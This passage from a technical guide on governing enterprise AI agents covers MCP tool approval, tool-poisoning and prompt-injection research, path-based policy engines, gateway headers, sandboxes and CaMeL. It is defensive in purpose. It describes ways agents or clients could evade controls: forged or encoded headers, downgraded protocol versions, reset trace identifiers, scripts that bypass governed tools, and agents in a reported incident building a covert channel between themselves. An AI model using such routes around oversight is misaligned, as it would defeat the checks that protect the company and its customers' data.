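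If the operator had made the field required, the call at 9:30 would have failed. The design document allows a client to fetch the list early after such an error, so a changed definition can arrive during a task. The hash check must therefore run on every fetch. Clients can also subscribe to notifications of changes, but a dishonest operator can withhold them.

A gateway can accidentally lengthen the delay, because each client counts the hour from when it receives the list. If a gateway stores the list at 9:00 and passes it to a client at 9:59 without reducing the period, the client may keep the old definition until 10:59. The gateway should subtract the time it has held the list from the period. Long lists arrive in pages, each with its own period, and pages fetched at different times may be inconsistent. A company that hashes the whole list should therefore fetch every page again from the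 beginning.

The July version also requires requests sent over the web to carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can block an unapproved tool without reading the rest of the request. The hash check is still necessary, and because a call contains the tool's name and arguments but not its description, the gateway must also inspect the tool lists that servers return.

### Why a fixed definition does not fix behaviour

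As with any remote service, the operator of the exchange-rate tool could leave the tool's definition and hash unchanged but start returning false rates, storing every query or adding instructions to the results. The NSA warns that such changes to an approved server often don't trigger a new review, and that users may never learn of them.

What a company can hold constant depends on what it has approved.

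| Approved item | What a hash can cover | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Tool on a remote server | The name, description and schema | The program behind the tool and what its operator does with the data |
| Server that the company runs | The definition, the program and its libraries | Any outside service that the program contacts |
| Skill | Every file in the package | Web pages or other outside material that the instructions refer to |
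| MCP App | The tool's definition and the template for its interface | The data that the server sends to the interface |

A company can monitor a remote tool by repeating requests whose answers it already knows, such as the exchange rate on a particular day last year. This will catch an accidental fault or crude tampering, but not an operator who answers the test requests correctly and falsifies others. Limiting the data that reaches the tool is more dependable. An exchange-rate tool, for example, doesn't need customer data.

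NSA recommends running a local copy of the server for private data. The company then decides when the program changes, but it also becomes responsible for security fixes. Each fix changes the hash and requires another review, and delaying the review leaves a known weakness in place. NSA also advises keeping an inventory of deployed agents and tools, with their versions and patch history, so that the company can find every affected copy quickly. Running a local server is usually worth the work if it connects to customer records, but may not be if it provides public exchange rates.

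MCP Apps, an extension released with the July version, lets a tool's definition link to a web interface, such as a dashboard or a form, which the host displays inside the conversation. Approval therefore has to cover the interface as well as the tool. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that the interface runs in a sandboxed frame that cannot reach the host's page or cookies. The server declares the interface's template in advance so that the host can review it. According to the MCP project's announcement of the release candidate, actions started in the interface go through the same audit and consent process as direct tool calls.

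The template is separate from the definition that links to it, so it needs its own hash. The sandbox cannot prevent an interface from misleading the user. For example, a button labelled "Refresh" could request a payment. The host should therefore show the actual tool call and its arguments on its own approval screen, outside the frame.

### What studies of malicious tools have found

Most earlier tests of prompt injection put the malicious text in a tool's output, and they largely used simulated servers. MCPTox puts the text in the tool's description and uses real MCP servers. When its researchers simply moved attacks designed for outputs into descriptions, the success rate dropped sharply, so an agent can appear safe because the test used the wrong attacks. A vendor's good result on output injection is therefore poor evidence that its agent can resist a poisoned description.

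MCPTox dates from August 2025, and the leading developers have released several generations of models since. It is therefore more useful as an example of how to test agents than as an estimate of how often current ones would fail. A company should run a similar test on the model version listed in its own register.

Some researchers think the protocol itself needs to change. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) adapted existing agent security benchmarks to run through MCP. They also tested an extension called AttestMCP, which authenticates messages and requires evidence for the capabilities that servers declare. The extension reduced the attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4% and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each message.

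This is a large reduction, but Maloyan and Namiot were testing their own design, and about one attack in eight still succeeded. Verifying a server's capabilities also does not establish that its operator will use them honestly. MCP has changed since their study appeared in January. One of the three weaknesses they identified involved sampling, a feature that lets a server request text from the client's model, and MCP deprecated it in July. Companies can use authentication between servers and clients to block many attacks, but it cannot replace limits on the agent.

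There is less evidence about how common malicious tools are. VentureBeat reports that researchers at Queen's University examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers and found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% and tool poisoning in 5.5%, or about 104 servers. A company that chose ten of these servers at random would have about a 43% chance of including at least one with tool poisoning. Companies do not choose at random, and a popular server from a known publisher is probably safer than an abandoned experiment. Still, a risk that seems small for each server grows as an agent connects to more of them.

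The survey's rates apply to published code, so they are a weak guide to remote servers whose code outsiders cannot inspect. They also should not be applied to skills, which people write and distribute differently. MCPTox uses the term "tool poisoning" for malicious descriptions, while OWASP includes compromised tools and their outputs, so percentages from different studies may not measure the same thing.

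### Closed registries and open discovery

An agent limited to a closed registry can find only tools that the company has approved, while an agent with open discovery can search public sources and connect to whatever seems useful. The NSA advises caution with runtime discovery unless the company also checks a tool's origin or authorization. The attacks above that used name collisions and changed descriptions support this advice, because both depended on a system accepting a tool without comparing it to an approved copy.

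Open discovery has an advantage for tasks that nobody can plan in detail. A research agent may need an unusual chemical database only once, and a week-long review would take more effort than the answer is worth. A public registry can help the agent find the tool, but a company should not treat a listing as a security review.

A closed registry can also fail if slow approval leads employees to set up their own servers. OWASP calls these shadow MCP servers and notes that developers and researchers often start them as experiments, frequently with default passwords or excessive permissions. The NSA recommends scanning the company's network for them regularly, since servers may change ports. These scans will not find an employee's connection to an outside server, so the company also needs controls in the host or on outgoing traffic.

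The choice can differ between agents. The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, with public tools for public data and separate controls for anything confidential. A company could let an agent with no private data or credentials explore in a sandbox, provided someone checks its findings before the company relies on them. The report agent reads customer records and can email outsiders, so it should use a closed registry. If it needs a tool that isn't in the registry, it can request the tool and finish the rest of the report without it.

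The company can then match the length of each review to the tool's risk. A tool that receives two currency codes and returns a number could get a short review the same day, while one that reads customer records would go through the full procedure. If both reviews take six weeks, someone in finance will probably avoid the process by pasting the figures into an exchange-rate website.

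## Deciding whether a proposed action may proceed

A list of permitted tools can't stop the report agent from emailing customer records to an outsider, because the agent needs both the customer database and the email tool for its work. To stop that email without taking away either tool, the policy engine has to consider what the agent did earlier.

The order of the steps matters too. If the agent sends the email before it reads the records, the email can't contain them. Both orders use the same tools and permissions, so a rule based on tool names treats them alike. A filter that scans outgoing email would catch some leaks, such as a message full of bank account numbers, but would probably miss a paragraph in which the agent summarizes confidential sales talks in its own words.

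### Rules that depend on the path

Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function, π(A, P, s, Σ), which the engine evaluates before each action. It has four inputs:

- A is the agent, together with the facts in its register entry.
- P is the execution path so far, with the type, input and output of each completed step.
- s is the proposed action. The engine has its type and input, but no output exists yet.
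- Σ is a shared record of facts about all the company's agents, which the engine needs when one agent's reading limits what another may do.

The function returns the probability, from 0 to 1, that the action would violate the policy. It must be deterministic (the same inputs always give the same result) so that an auditor can later reproduce each decision from the log. Most of the paper's example policies return only 0 or 1. One returns 1 when a high-risk agent proposes an external action and its path contains no human approval.

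Ordinary access control is a special case of this function. It returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's permitted list and 1 if it isn't, and it ignores the path, the content of the action and the shared record. A company can therefore keep its existing permission lists and add path rules beside them. Instructions in a prompt don't fit the framework, because they make a bad action less likely but can't block one that the model proposes.

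The engine combines the results of all the policies into one score:

v = 1 − ∏(1 − π)

For each policy, 1 − π is the probability that the action complies. The engine multiplies these probabilities (∏) to get the chance that the action complies with every policy, then subtracts the result from 1 to get v, the chance that it violates at least one. If any policy returns 1, v is also 1, so low scores from other policies can't cancel a flat prohibition.

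The engine then compares v with the company's chosen thresholds to decide whether to allow, pause or block the action. A block ends the task. During a pause, the engine may add a warning to the agent's context or ask a person.

Kaptein and colleagues also set a goal for all of a company's agents together, which is to do as much useful work as possible while keeping the expected number of violating tasks below a risk budget, B. The goal must include useful work because an engine could otherwise meet any budget by blocking everything.

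Rereading a long path before each action would be slow, so the engine can keep a few values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, the number of steps taken and whether a person has given approval. If the agent reads data at level 2, then level 3, then level 1, the stored maximum goes from 2 to 3 and stays there. Kaptein and colleagues state that these values give exactly the same results as the full path for all their example policies.

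The summary works only for the rules it was designed for. Suppose the company adds a rule against emailing a competitor after reading that competitor's website. The three values above don't include which websites the agent has visited, so the engine would have to search the full log of every task already running. A stored maximum also never falls, so an agent that opens one customer record at step 3 keeps that record's level until the task ends, even if its email only arranges a meeting. If the agent saves a note for a later session, the level should be saved with the note.

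### Scoring the report agent's email

Suppose the company grades data from 0 to 5, puts customer records at level 3 and limits the agent to 200 steps. Two of the paper's policies return values between 0 and 1. For an action that sends data outside, the first returns the highest sensitivity level read so far divided by the maximum level, here 3/5 or 0.6. The second returns the number of steps taken divided by the limit, which is 40/200 or 0.2 after 40 steps. The combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.2), or 0.68.

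| Proposed action | Sensitivity score | Step score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email after 40 steps, with customer records read | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Email after 40 steps, with no sensitive data read | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Email after 150 steps, with customer records read | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Saving a file internally after 41 steps, with customer records read | 0 | 0.205 | 0.205 |

If the company pauses actions at 0.5 and blocks them at 0.9, the first email waits for a decision and the second goes out, whereas access control would have allowed both.

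The email after 150 steps shows a weakness in using one number. The engine blocks it because the agent took more steps to reach it, even though its contents may be identical to those of the first email. A step limit helps catch an agent stuck in a loop, but it has little to do with whether an email leaks data. Anyone reviewing the decision therefore needs to see the separate scores.

An engine that followed only these two policies would pause the first email again after a person approved it. The approval becomes step 41, which raises the step score to 0.205 and v slightly to 0.682, while the sensitivity score stays at 0.6. The company has to add a rule that recognizes an approval for this particular message.

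### Problems with the arithmetic

The formula for v assumes that violations of different policies are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose one rule checks for customer data in outgoing email and another checks for email sent after a customer database query. Both detect the same leak, and each returns 0.6. The formula gives 1 − (0.4 × 0.4), or 0.84, although the chance of a leak is still 0.6.

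For the report agent's scores of 0.6 and 0.2, the true chance could be anywhere from 0.6, if the smaller risk occurs only with the larger one, to 0.8, if they never occur together. The formula gives 0.68 without any evidence that this value is right. The problem gets worse with more rules. Twenty rules that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64, which could stop an action that no single rule scores as serious. Kaptein and colleagues say at one point that the score does not grow artificially with the number of policies, but they acknowledge this effect in their list of open problems. A simple remedy is to group the rules that detect the same fault and use only the highest score in each group.

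The individual scores aren't measured probabilities either. A sensitivity of 3 out of 5 becomes 0.6 because someone chose a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, with customer records still at level 3, the same email would score 0.3. To find the real probability, reviewers would have to examine many past emails that scored 0.6 and count the violations. If they found two in a hundred, the score should have been 0.02. The paper says that there are not yet enough logs with reviewers' judgements to do this, and that Kyvvu's product treats its scores as signs of severity.

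The risk budget depends on these scores. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of B = 0.1, which means the company accepts that, of the tasks running at any moment, an expected 0.1 will complete with a violation. The report agent's email, at 0.68, would use almost seven times that budget. If 1,000 tasks share the budget, each may contribute an average of only 0.0001, while ten tasks could contribute 0.01 each, so a fixed budget becomes stricter as the company runs more agents. A limit per task would avoid this, but a limit as low as 0.0001 would be hard to verify because the company should expect only one violation in 10,000 tasks.

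Another problem is that the budget uses the score at a task's final step. Suppose the report agent sends its email with a score of 0.68 and then finishes by saving a copy internally, as in the last row of the table. The task would count as about 0.2, because the sensitivity policy returns 0 for an internal action. It would make more sense to use the highest score of any action that ran.

The paper reports no experiment, so it offers no evidence that these scores reduce leaks or that a company could set B sensibly. It also assumes that agents do not plan around the engine, for example by finding a series of low-scoring steps that together achieve something forbidden. The paper calls this assumption reasonable for current agents but fragile. It has looked weaker since the attack on Hugging Face in July, when agents that were supposed to work in isolation built a channel between themselves.

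Checking the path is still workable despite these objections, because most path rules don't need probabilities. An action either satisfies or breaks a rule such as "No external email after reading customer records unless a person has approved this message." Kaptein and colleagues expect most rules in practice to be of this kind, and suggest keeping a library of templates so compliance staff can fill in the details without programming. They also recommend running each new rule without enforcement at first and checking what it would have stopped. A company could begin with a dozen such rules and use graduated scores only to decide which paused actions a reviewer should look at first.

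### Where to put the check

A rule is only useful if an agent can't bypass it. A company can enforce rules in the host, at each server or at a gateway, a service that all calls to tools or other agents pass through.

| Place | What the check can use | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| In the host | The full path, the context and calls to local tools | Code in the same process may switch it off or go around it, and every host needs its own copy. |
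| At each server | Detailed knowledge of the server's data and the caller's permissions | The server receives only its own calls, so it can't connect a database query with a later email. |
| At a gateway | Calls from many agents to many servers, under one set of rules | Calls that take another route, including those to local tools, never reach it. |

A check in the host is convenient because the host already has the whole path. In *AGENTAO*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe such a system for agents on a user's own computer, but they claim no formal safety guarantee. The model only proposes actions, and the host decides whether to authorize them. This separation is fairly strong while the model can only write tool calls, because it cannot alter the host. It is much weaker if the agent can run programs inside the host's process.

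Some checks depend on the agent's cooperation. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the engine but could skip the call, from enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing through the engine. They describe agents using Kyvvu's product as calling the engine before each step. This is enforced compliance only if the software around the agent makes the call unavoidable. A buyer can test this by removing the call and seeing whether the tool still runs.

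Servers should enforce their own permissions no matter where the other checks run. If the report agent's database account can't read payroll, a mistake at the gateway won't expose payroll. The gateway is a good place for the registry check and for limits that apply to every agent. Path rules can run there too if the host sends the gateway the facts it lacks, such as that the agent read a file locally. Each arrangement needs a rule for failures. Kaptein and colleagues argue that if the engine stops responding, a company with regulatory duties must block its agents' actions until the engine recovers.

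### What a gateway can learn from MCP's headers

A web request consists of headers, which are short labelled lines, followed by a body, which contains the main data. Until July 2026, MCP put the tool's name only in the body, so a gateway had to parse the whole message to find it. Many firewalls couldn't do this. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a security team that wants to limit each customer to ten database queries a minute and stop test systems from running queries in one region. Körbächer writes that companies mostly didn't write such rules because they were impractical to enforce.

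In the July version, the `Mcp-Method` header gives the kind of request, and `Mcp-Name` gives the tool's name. When the report agent sends its email, the headers might contain `tools/call` and `send_email`. A gateway still has to decrypt the connection to read them, because the encryption covers headers as well as bodies.

The region in Körbächer's example is one of the tool's arguments, and arguments normally stay in the body. A server's developer can mark an argument in the tool's schema so that clients copy it into a header such as `Mcp-Param-Region`. This works only for text, whole numbers and true-or-false values. Model Context Protocol's design document for the headers advises developers not to mark passwords or personal information, because every system along the route can read the headers. An email's recipient and text will therefore usually be missing from them.

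A gateway that reads only headers can detect that the report agent is trying to send an email, but not who will receive it, what it contains or what the agent read beforehand. It can therefore enforce access control but not the path rule that the company needs. To enforce that rule, the gateway must also read the body of each `send_email` request and keep a record of the task. It can still use headers to decide which requests need this inspection, since a request for public exchange rates may not.

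A compromised client could also send a false header, such as `search` when the body contains `send_email`. The gateway would then approve one action and the server would perform another. A server that processes the body must reject such a request, and Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* assigns the error code -32020 to this mismatch. The gateway therefore relies on the server to compare the header and body. If the company doesn't run the server, the gateway should compare them itself before it allows anything sensitive.

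Older versions of MCP have no such comparison. A gateway that enforces rules on headers should therefore also read the `MCP-Protocol-Version` header and refuse requests that omit it or specify an older version. Körbächer suggests that a company could instead send older traffic to a gateway that inspects request bodies. Without one of these measures, a client could avoid the rules by specifying an older version.

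Encoding can also prevent a rule from matching. Headers can hold only a limited set of characters, so clients convert other text to a format called Base64. In Körbächer's example, a rule about the region São Paulo never matches if the gateway compares the encoded text. A hostile client could probably encode an ordinary name such as `send_email` too, because servers aren't required to reject a request for unnecessary encoding. The gateway should decode names before comparing them. It should also work from a list of permitted tools and refuse any name it can't match.

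The announcement of Model Context Protocol's July version says gateways can "route and authorize on headers directly", but the design document warns against trusting values copied from arguments for security decisions. The two statements are compatible if a gateway uses headers to refuse requests and never to grant extra access. For example, if a header names a customer's account, the gateway or server must still check that the access token permits that account.

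Since MCP removed sessions in July, a gateway can no longer use a server's session identifier to group an agent's calls, which makes part of path checking harder. Körbächer notes that MCP now has standard fields for tracing a request through several systems, but these are in the request body. The client also fills them in, and an agent that could start new traces at will could reset its step count and sensitivity level to zero. The host should therefore give each task an identifier that the agent can't change, and the gateway should check that this identifier belongs with the access token.

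### Fixed rules and model judges

A fixed rule can test whether the agent has read customer records, but it can't easily test whether an email reveals something from them. The main argument for using a second AI model as a judge is that it can compare the draft email with the records. It might flag "our largest client in Leeds is leaving" as disclosing a confidential fact, even though the sentence contains no name or account number.

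Kaptein and colleagues argue against letting a model make the final decision. A model may give different answers to the same question, in which case an auditor can't reproduce the decision and the company can't say exactly what its policy prevents. One injected instruction could also mislead both the agent's model and the model judging its action, a danger Shavit and colleagues raised in 2023. Persuasive text can't change the result of a rule that counts steps or compares a sensitivity level, and running such a rule takes almost no compute. Kaptein and colleagues argue from principle and do not measure how the two approaches perform.

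A deterministic rule can still be wrong. If someone has labelled the customer database as public, a rule based on sensitivity labels will allow every leak from it. A fixed rule can also be too broad. If it blocks all external email after the agent reads customer records, it will block meeting invitations as well as leaks.

The two approaches can work together if the judge can only add restrictions. The fixed rules run first, and the judge cannot release an action they have blocked, so they still protect the company if an attacker fools the judge. If the rules would allow an email, the judge reads the draft and can have the engine pause it. The engine treats the judge's answer as another step in the path, which is how Kaptein and colleagues would fit such a model into their framework. The log should store the judge's model version, input and answer. An auditor who asks the judge again may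 not get the same answer, but can confirm that the engine responded correctly to the answer it received.

### What tests of runtime rules have found

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) reports measurements of fixed rules written in AgentSpec, a small language for writing rules about agents. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses stop the agent, run a prepared action or return the problem to the model to propose something else. The software checks rules before an action, after its result arrives and when the agent finishes.

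For the largest test, Wang and colleagues gave 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, to an agent that writes and runs Python programs. They report that AgentSpec prevented unsafe execution in more than 90% of cases. According to their table, the agent tried to run a program 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. In two categories the rules flagged nothing, because the agent's 58 programs did not contain the fault that the instruction asked for. Without those 58, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%, which is probably the basis of the reported figure.

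Most of the other misses were programs that can reveal secrets indirectly through side effects such as timing. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs in this category. The rules also raised false alarms. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58 of the 333 (17%) because they judged them harmless. In everyday use, a user would make that decision and may have less time and expertise.

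A second test used an agent that controls a robot in a household. Without rules, it completed between 0% and 79% of dangerous tasks, such as pouring water on a laptop, depending on which of ten categories the task belonged to. With rules, it completed none of them, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a modest drop in this setting. In a third test, on self-driving software, the rules ensured compliance in all eight traffic scenarios.

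These results are encouraging about known dangers but less informative about new ones. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from detailed descriptions of the risks in the tests, which gave the rules a large advantage over those a company would write before an unexpected failure. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, they caught 87.26% of the risky programs in the part of the test that o1 had not seen. For the household robot, the model's rules were usually right when they flagged a task but missed about 29% of the dangerous ones. They prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Current models are much stronger than o1 and may well write better rules. The test categories did not include the report agent's harder problem, which is data leaking through a series of permitted calls to separate tools.

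More recently, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,000 randomized trials, using simulated robots, of a system that checks actions before they start and monitors them as they run. The system intercepted 96.2% of unauthorized actions, but other methods that check actions before execution did equally well. When conditions changed after an action had begun, the new system detected 61.3% of the changes, while the other methods detected none. It also reduced the share of unsafe actions that continued from 100% to 22.2%.

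Qin and colleagues tested their own design, and a robot arm's movements are easier to monitor than the meaning of an email. Their finding about timing still applies to office agents whose actions take a while. If the report agent starts a two-hour data export and an administrator withdraws its access after ten minutes, a check that ran only at the start won't stop it.

### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

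A company can now install a toolkit such as Microsoft's instead of building its own engine. The toolkit's seven packages cover policy checks, agent identity, execution limits, reliability, compliance reports, plugins and model training. Developers can write rules in YAML, a common configuration format, or in Rego or Cedar, two existing languages for access rules. The code is open source, so a company can inspect how the toolkit reaches a decision.

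In *Governance at the Speed of Agents*, Siddique (2026) shows the engine running inside the agent's own process, without a separate gateway. The example is a bank's loan assistant with tools for checking credit scores, looking up rates and approving small loans. The rules permit only the first two, so the engine should refuse any call to the approval tool, even though the model has it. This is access control, but the toolkit also supports a check closer to the path rules above. The agent declares the actions it plans to take, a person or system approves the plan, and the engine compares each later action with that plan.

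If an agent departs from its approved plan, that check can be set to apply a soft block, which lets the action go ahead but lowers the agent's trust score and sends an alert, or a hard block, which denies the action. Siddique's sample code uses a soft block for a plan that includes transferring money. The company should choose a hard block for the report agent's email, because an alert would arrive after the data had left.

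The toolkit can also limit the combined calls of several agents. In Siddique's example, three agents make 40, 35 and 30 calls in a minute, and the engine slows them down because the total of 105 exceeds their joint limit of 100. This works only if every agent's calls reach the counter. Microsoft describes the policy engine as stateless, meaning it keeps nothing between checks. This makes it easy to run many copies, but another component must then store the path and supply the relevant facts at each check.

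Microsoft claims that the toolkit was the first to address all ten of OWASP's risks for agentic applications, based on its own matching of features to risks. For goal hijacking, it lists a classifier that estimates an agent's intent from meaning, which may give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Microsoft also reports a very short delay for each decision and more than 9,500 software tests, which check that the code behaves as its programmers intended. Neither announcement includes figures for how many harmful actions the toolkit stops or how many legitimate ones it refuses. Siddique also writes that the sample policies are illustrations, not production-ready configurations, and that the toolkit doesn't guarantee compliance with any regulation.

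A company can obtain the missing figures for its own agents by replaying recorded tasks through the engine without enforcement. Some of the tasks should contain planted leaks, such as an email that paraphrases a customer record. Reviewers then count the leaks the rules missed and the ordinary emails they would have stopped. The test works for any engine, and the company should repeat it after changing a rule, because a new rule may interact with the old ones.

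## Governing agents that write code or operate a screen

A rule about the order of the report agent's steps works only if the policy engine receives every step. Many agents now write a short program that calls several tools, and the model receives only what the program prints at the end. Other agents click and type on a screen, where an action may consist only of pixel coordinates. In both cases, a policy engine that checks only the model's own calls may lack enough information to judge them.

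### Why agents write programs to call tools

When a model calls tools one at a time, every result passes through its context. Anthropic's November 2025 post *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of an agent that copies the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting into a customer database. The model reads the transcript and then writes it out again in the next call, which can add 50,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process and providers charge for).

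Tool definitions also take up space in the context. In one favourable example from the post, an agent that opens only the code files defining the tools it needs uses 2,000 tokens instead of 150,000, a saving of 98.7%. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) reports that scripts cut average usage on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 tokens to 27,297. It also describes an agent that checks which of 20 employees overspent their travel budgets. If the agent makes separate calls, more than 2,000 expense items enter the context and the model has to add them up, whereas a script can do the sums and give the model only two or three names.

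The technique is now a standard feature of the main platforms. OpenAI introduced it with GPT-5.6, and its *Model guidance* also lists it for GPT-6. Anthropic's current documentation, *Programmatic tool calling*, covers most of its models from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 5.5. In Anthropic's tests, scripts reduced billed input tokens by about 38% for a project-management agent with 75 tools, but raised costs by about 8% on customer service tasks that needed only one or two calls per turn. A company therefore has little reason to enable scripts for an agent that makes a few small calls.

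### Five calls in one script

Suppose the report agent writes this program, in which `build_report` is ordinary code that arranges the figures:

```
customers = search_customers(quarter="Q2")
ledger = query_finance(quarter="Q2")
page = fetch_page(competitor_page)
rate = get_exchange_rate("USD", "GBP")
report = build_report(customers, ledger, page, rate)
send_email(to=investor, body=report)
print("Report sent")
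```

The program makes the same five tool calls that the model could have made separately, but it changes what each party can see.

| Party | Five separate calls | One script |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Every result, before it chooses the next call | Only the words "Report sent" |
| Host | The name and arguments of each call before it runs | The program, and each call only if the program pauses for the host |
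| Reviewer | Five proposed actions in order | One proposed action, with a program to read |

The host's position depends on where the program runs. In the services that Anthropic and OpenAI operate, the program pauses whenever it needs one of the deploying company's tools. The host receives the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the program. Each request has a `caller` field that links it to the program, so the policy engine can check all five calls and record them in the execution path.

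A company can also run the program inside its own application, with the tools available as local functions. Anthropic says this option needs the least rebuilding, but warns that it runs untrusted code outside a sandbox. Unless the developers add a check to each function, only the request to run code and its result are visible to the host.

The engine must also use the script's calls to update its record of the task. If the script reads customer records, the task's sensitivity level should rise even though the records never entered the model's context. Otherwise the model could later send an email that the engine would treat as harmless.

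### What an approval of "run code" leaves open

A person who approves a program often cannot know what it will do. The code above sends one email, but a similar program could loop through the results of a customer database query and send ten thousand, depending on what the query returns. The reviewer can't read the report because the program hasn't built it yet. A hash of the code would not help, since the same code can act differently on different data.

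The program may also avoid the company's tools altogether. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that writes its own function for sending email, bypassing the governed email tool. A policy engine that examined only the model's calls would record one use of the permitted code tool.

A tool result, such as a competitor's web page, could also contain text that works as code, and a badly written script might execute it. Anthropic therefore advises developers to validate results from outside sources.

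OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends direct calls for actions that change something or need approval. It also tells developers to check the arguments and permissions of every call, including those made by a program. The report agent's script could therefore gather the data and draft the report, and the model would ask to send the email in a separate, direct call so that a reviewer could read the finished message first.

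Both companies let developers specify whether the model, a program or either may call a tool. Anthropic's documentation says this setting "guides" the model, so the host should enforce it. For example, if only the model may call `send_email`, the host should refuse any `send_email` request whose `caller` field names a program.

### Building a boundary around the program

Checks on individual tools help only if the program has no other way to act. A company can close off the alternatives in this order:

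1. Run the program in a sandbox. Restrictions built into the operating system start quickly, but Anthropic notes that the program still shares the system's kernel, or core, with everything else on the computer. A flaw in the kernel could let the program out. A virtual machine has its own kernel but takes longer to start.
2. Remove direct network access. OpenAI's runtime has none, and it also lacks a general file system and the ability to install software. If a program does need the network, its traffic should go through a proxy that permits only certain destinations.
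3. Offer tools only through a proxy that applies the same rules as it would to a direct call. The proxy checks the tool against the registry, examines the arguments and adds the call to the task's path.
4. Keep credentials outside the sandbox. The proxy attaches the access token after it has allowed the call. Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* describes a vault that works this way, from which the platform adds the right credential to each MCP connection. An attacker who controls the program can't copy the token, though he can still ask the proxy to use it.
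5. Limit time and volume. The company should cap the program's running time, its calls to each tool and the amount of data it can send. A limit on model requests would miss a loop, because one request can start thousands of tool calls.

Time limits must cover the sandbox as well as the program. A tool call on Anthropic's service times out after about four minutes, but a company can reuse the same container for 30 days. Files left from one task could then affect another, so a sensitive task should start in a new container.

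Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recommends treating permission to contact a domain as permission to do anything the agent can do there. If the report agent may contact a file-storage service, a malicious script could upload customer records to an attacker's account on that service. To prevent this, the proxy would have to check which account a request uses as well as its destination. Anthropic also reports that some boundaries in its own products have failed, and that newly written components proved less dependable than established isolation software.

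A good sandbox also reduces the number of decisions people have to make. Anthropic says that permission requests in its coding agent fell by 84% after it added one, because the agent could work freely inside the boundary. But isolation can hide the agent from a company's security software, which normally can't monitor activity inside a virtual machine on an employee's computer. Anthropic's current remedy is to let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which is slower than live monitoring. NIST considers some form of containment necessary for agents on employees' own computers, either a sandbox or a hardened version of the software around the model.

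### How code can make governance stronger

Code also gives a company controls that separate tool calls lack. Intermediate results can stay in the sandbox, so a program can move personal data between two systems without passing it to the model. In an example from Anthropic, the MCP client replaces each customer's email address with a placeholder before the data reaches the model, so the model can't accidentally repeat the address. The client restores the address when the program passes it to an approved tool.

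Unlike separate calls, a program also shows the order of its actions and the conditions for each one before any of them runs. A reviewer can test it on made-up data, and software can trace which values would reach the email.

These advantages are limited if the model reads a program's output and then writes another program. An instruction hidden on a competitor's web page could appear in the first output and influence the second program. To prevent this, the system has to settle the whole plan before anyone outside the company can influence it.

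### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) is the best-known design of this kind. It separates planning from reading and tracks where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts, which would handle the quarterly report as follows.

1. A privileged model receives the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes the whole program in a restricted form of Python and never sees what the tools return.
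2. An interpreter, a piece of ordinary software, runs the program. It stores each result as a variable with labels for its source and for who may read it. The customer records might have the label "customer database, finance staff only".
3. When the program needs a price from the competitor's page, the interpreter gives the page to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return an answer, which the interpreter stores with its own labels.
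4. The interpreter tracks how values combine. The finished report depends on the customer records and the web page, so the labels of both still apply to it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels. The policy can refuse to email the report to anyone who may not read the customer records.

Suppose the competitor's page contains an instruction to send the customer list to another address. The privileged model never reads the page, so the instruction can't add an email to the program. It may still cause the quarantined model to return a false price. If the policy permits the page as a source of prices, it won't block the false price, and the report will go out with the wrong figure. Outside data can also affect which branch of the program runs, but only among branches the privileged model has already written.

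The protection depends on trustworthy inputs to the privileged model. CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned description could alter the plan. The company therefore still has to review tools before admitting them. An employee who pastes an attacker's text into her request would cause the same problem.

### What CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as banking and travel booking in simulated applications while attackers plant instructions in the data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) write in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that, in published evaluations, CaMeL provides much better security than defenses that filter tools or mark untrusted text, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks.

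Other groups have found larger drawbacks to CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's released code and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task. In *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens, more than twice as many as the rival defences Progent and DRIFT. Replacing a series of tool calls with code saves tokens, but CaMeL can add more tokens than this saves.

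All three papers promote other defences, and an adapted version may perform worse than the original. Still, the security score should be read alongside the number of completed tasks, because an agent that does nothing also resists every attack. *CapLite* (2026) describes a banking test with a small model, Qwen3-8B, in which CaMeL made no payment to the attacker but returned an empty answer. With an even smaller model, CaMeL made 30 model calls on a harmless task without running any tools. CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program without seeing the data, so it should fail fewer tasks with a stronger model.

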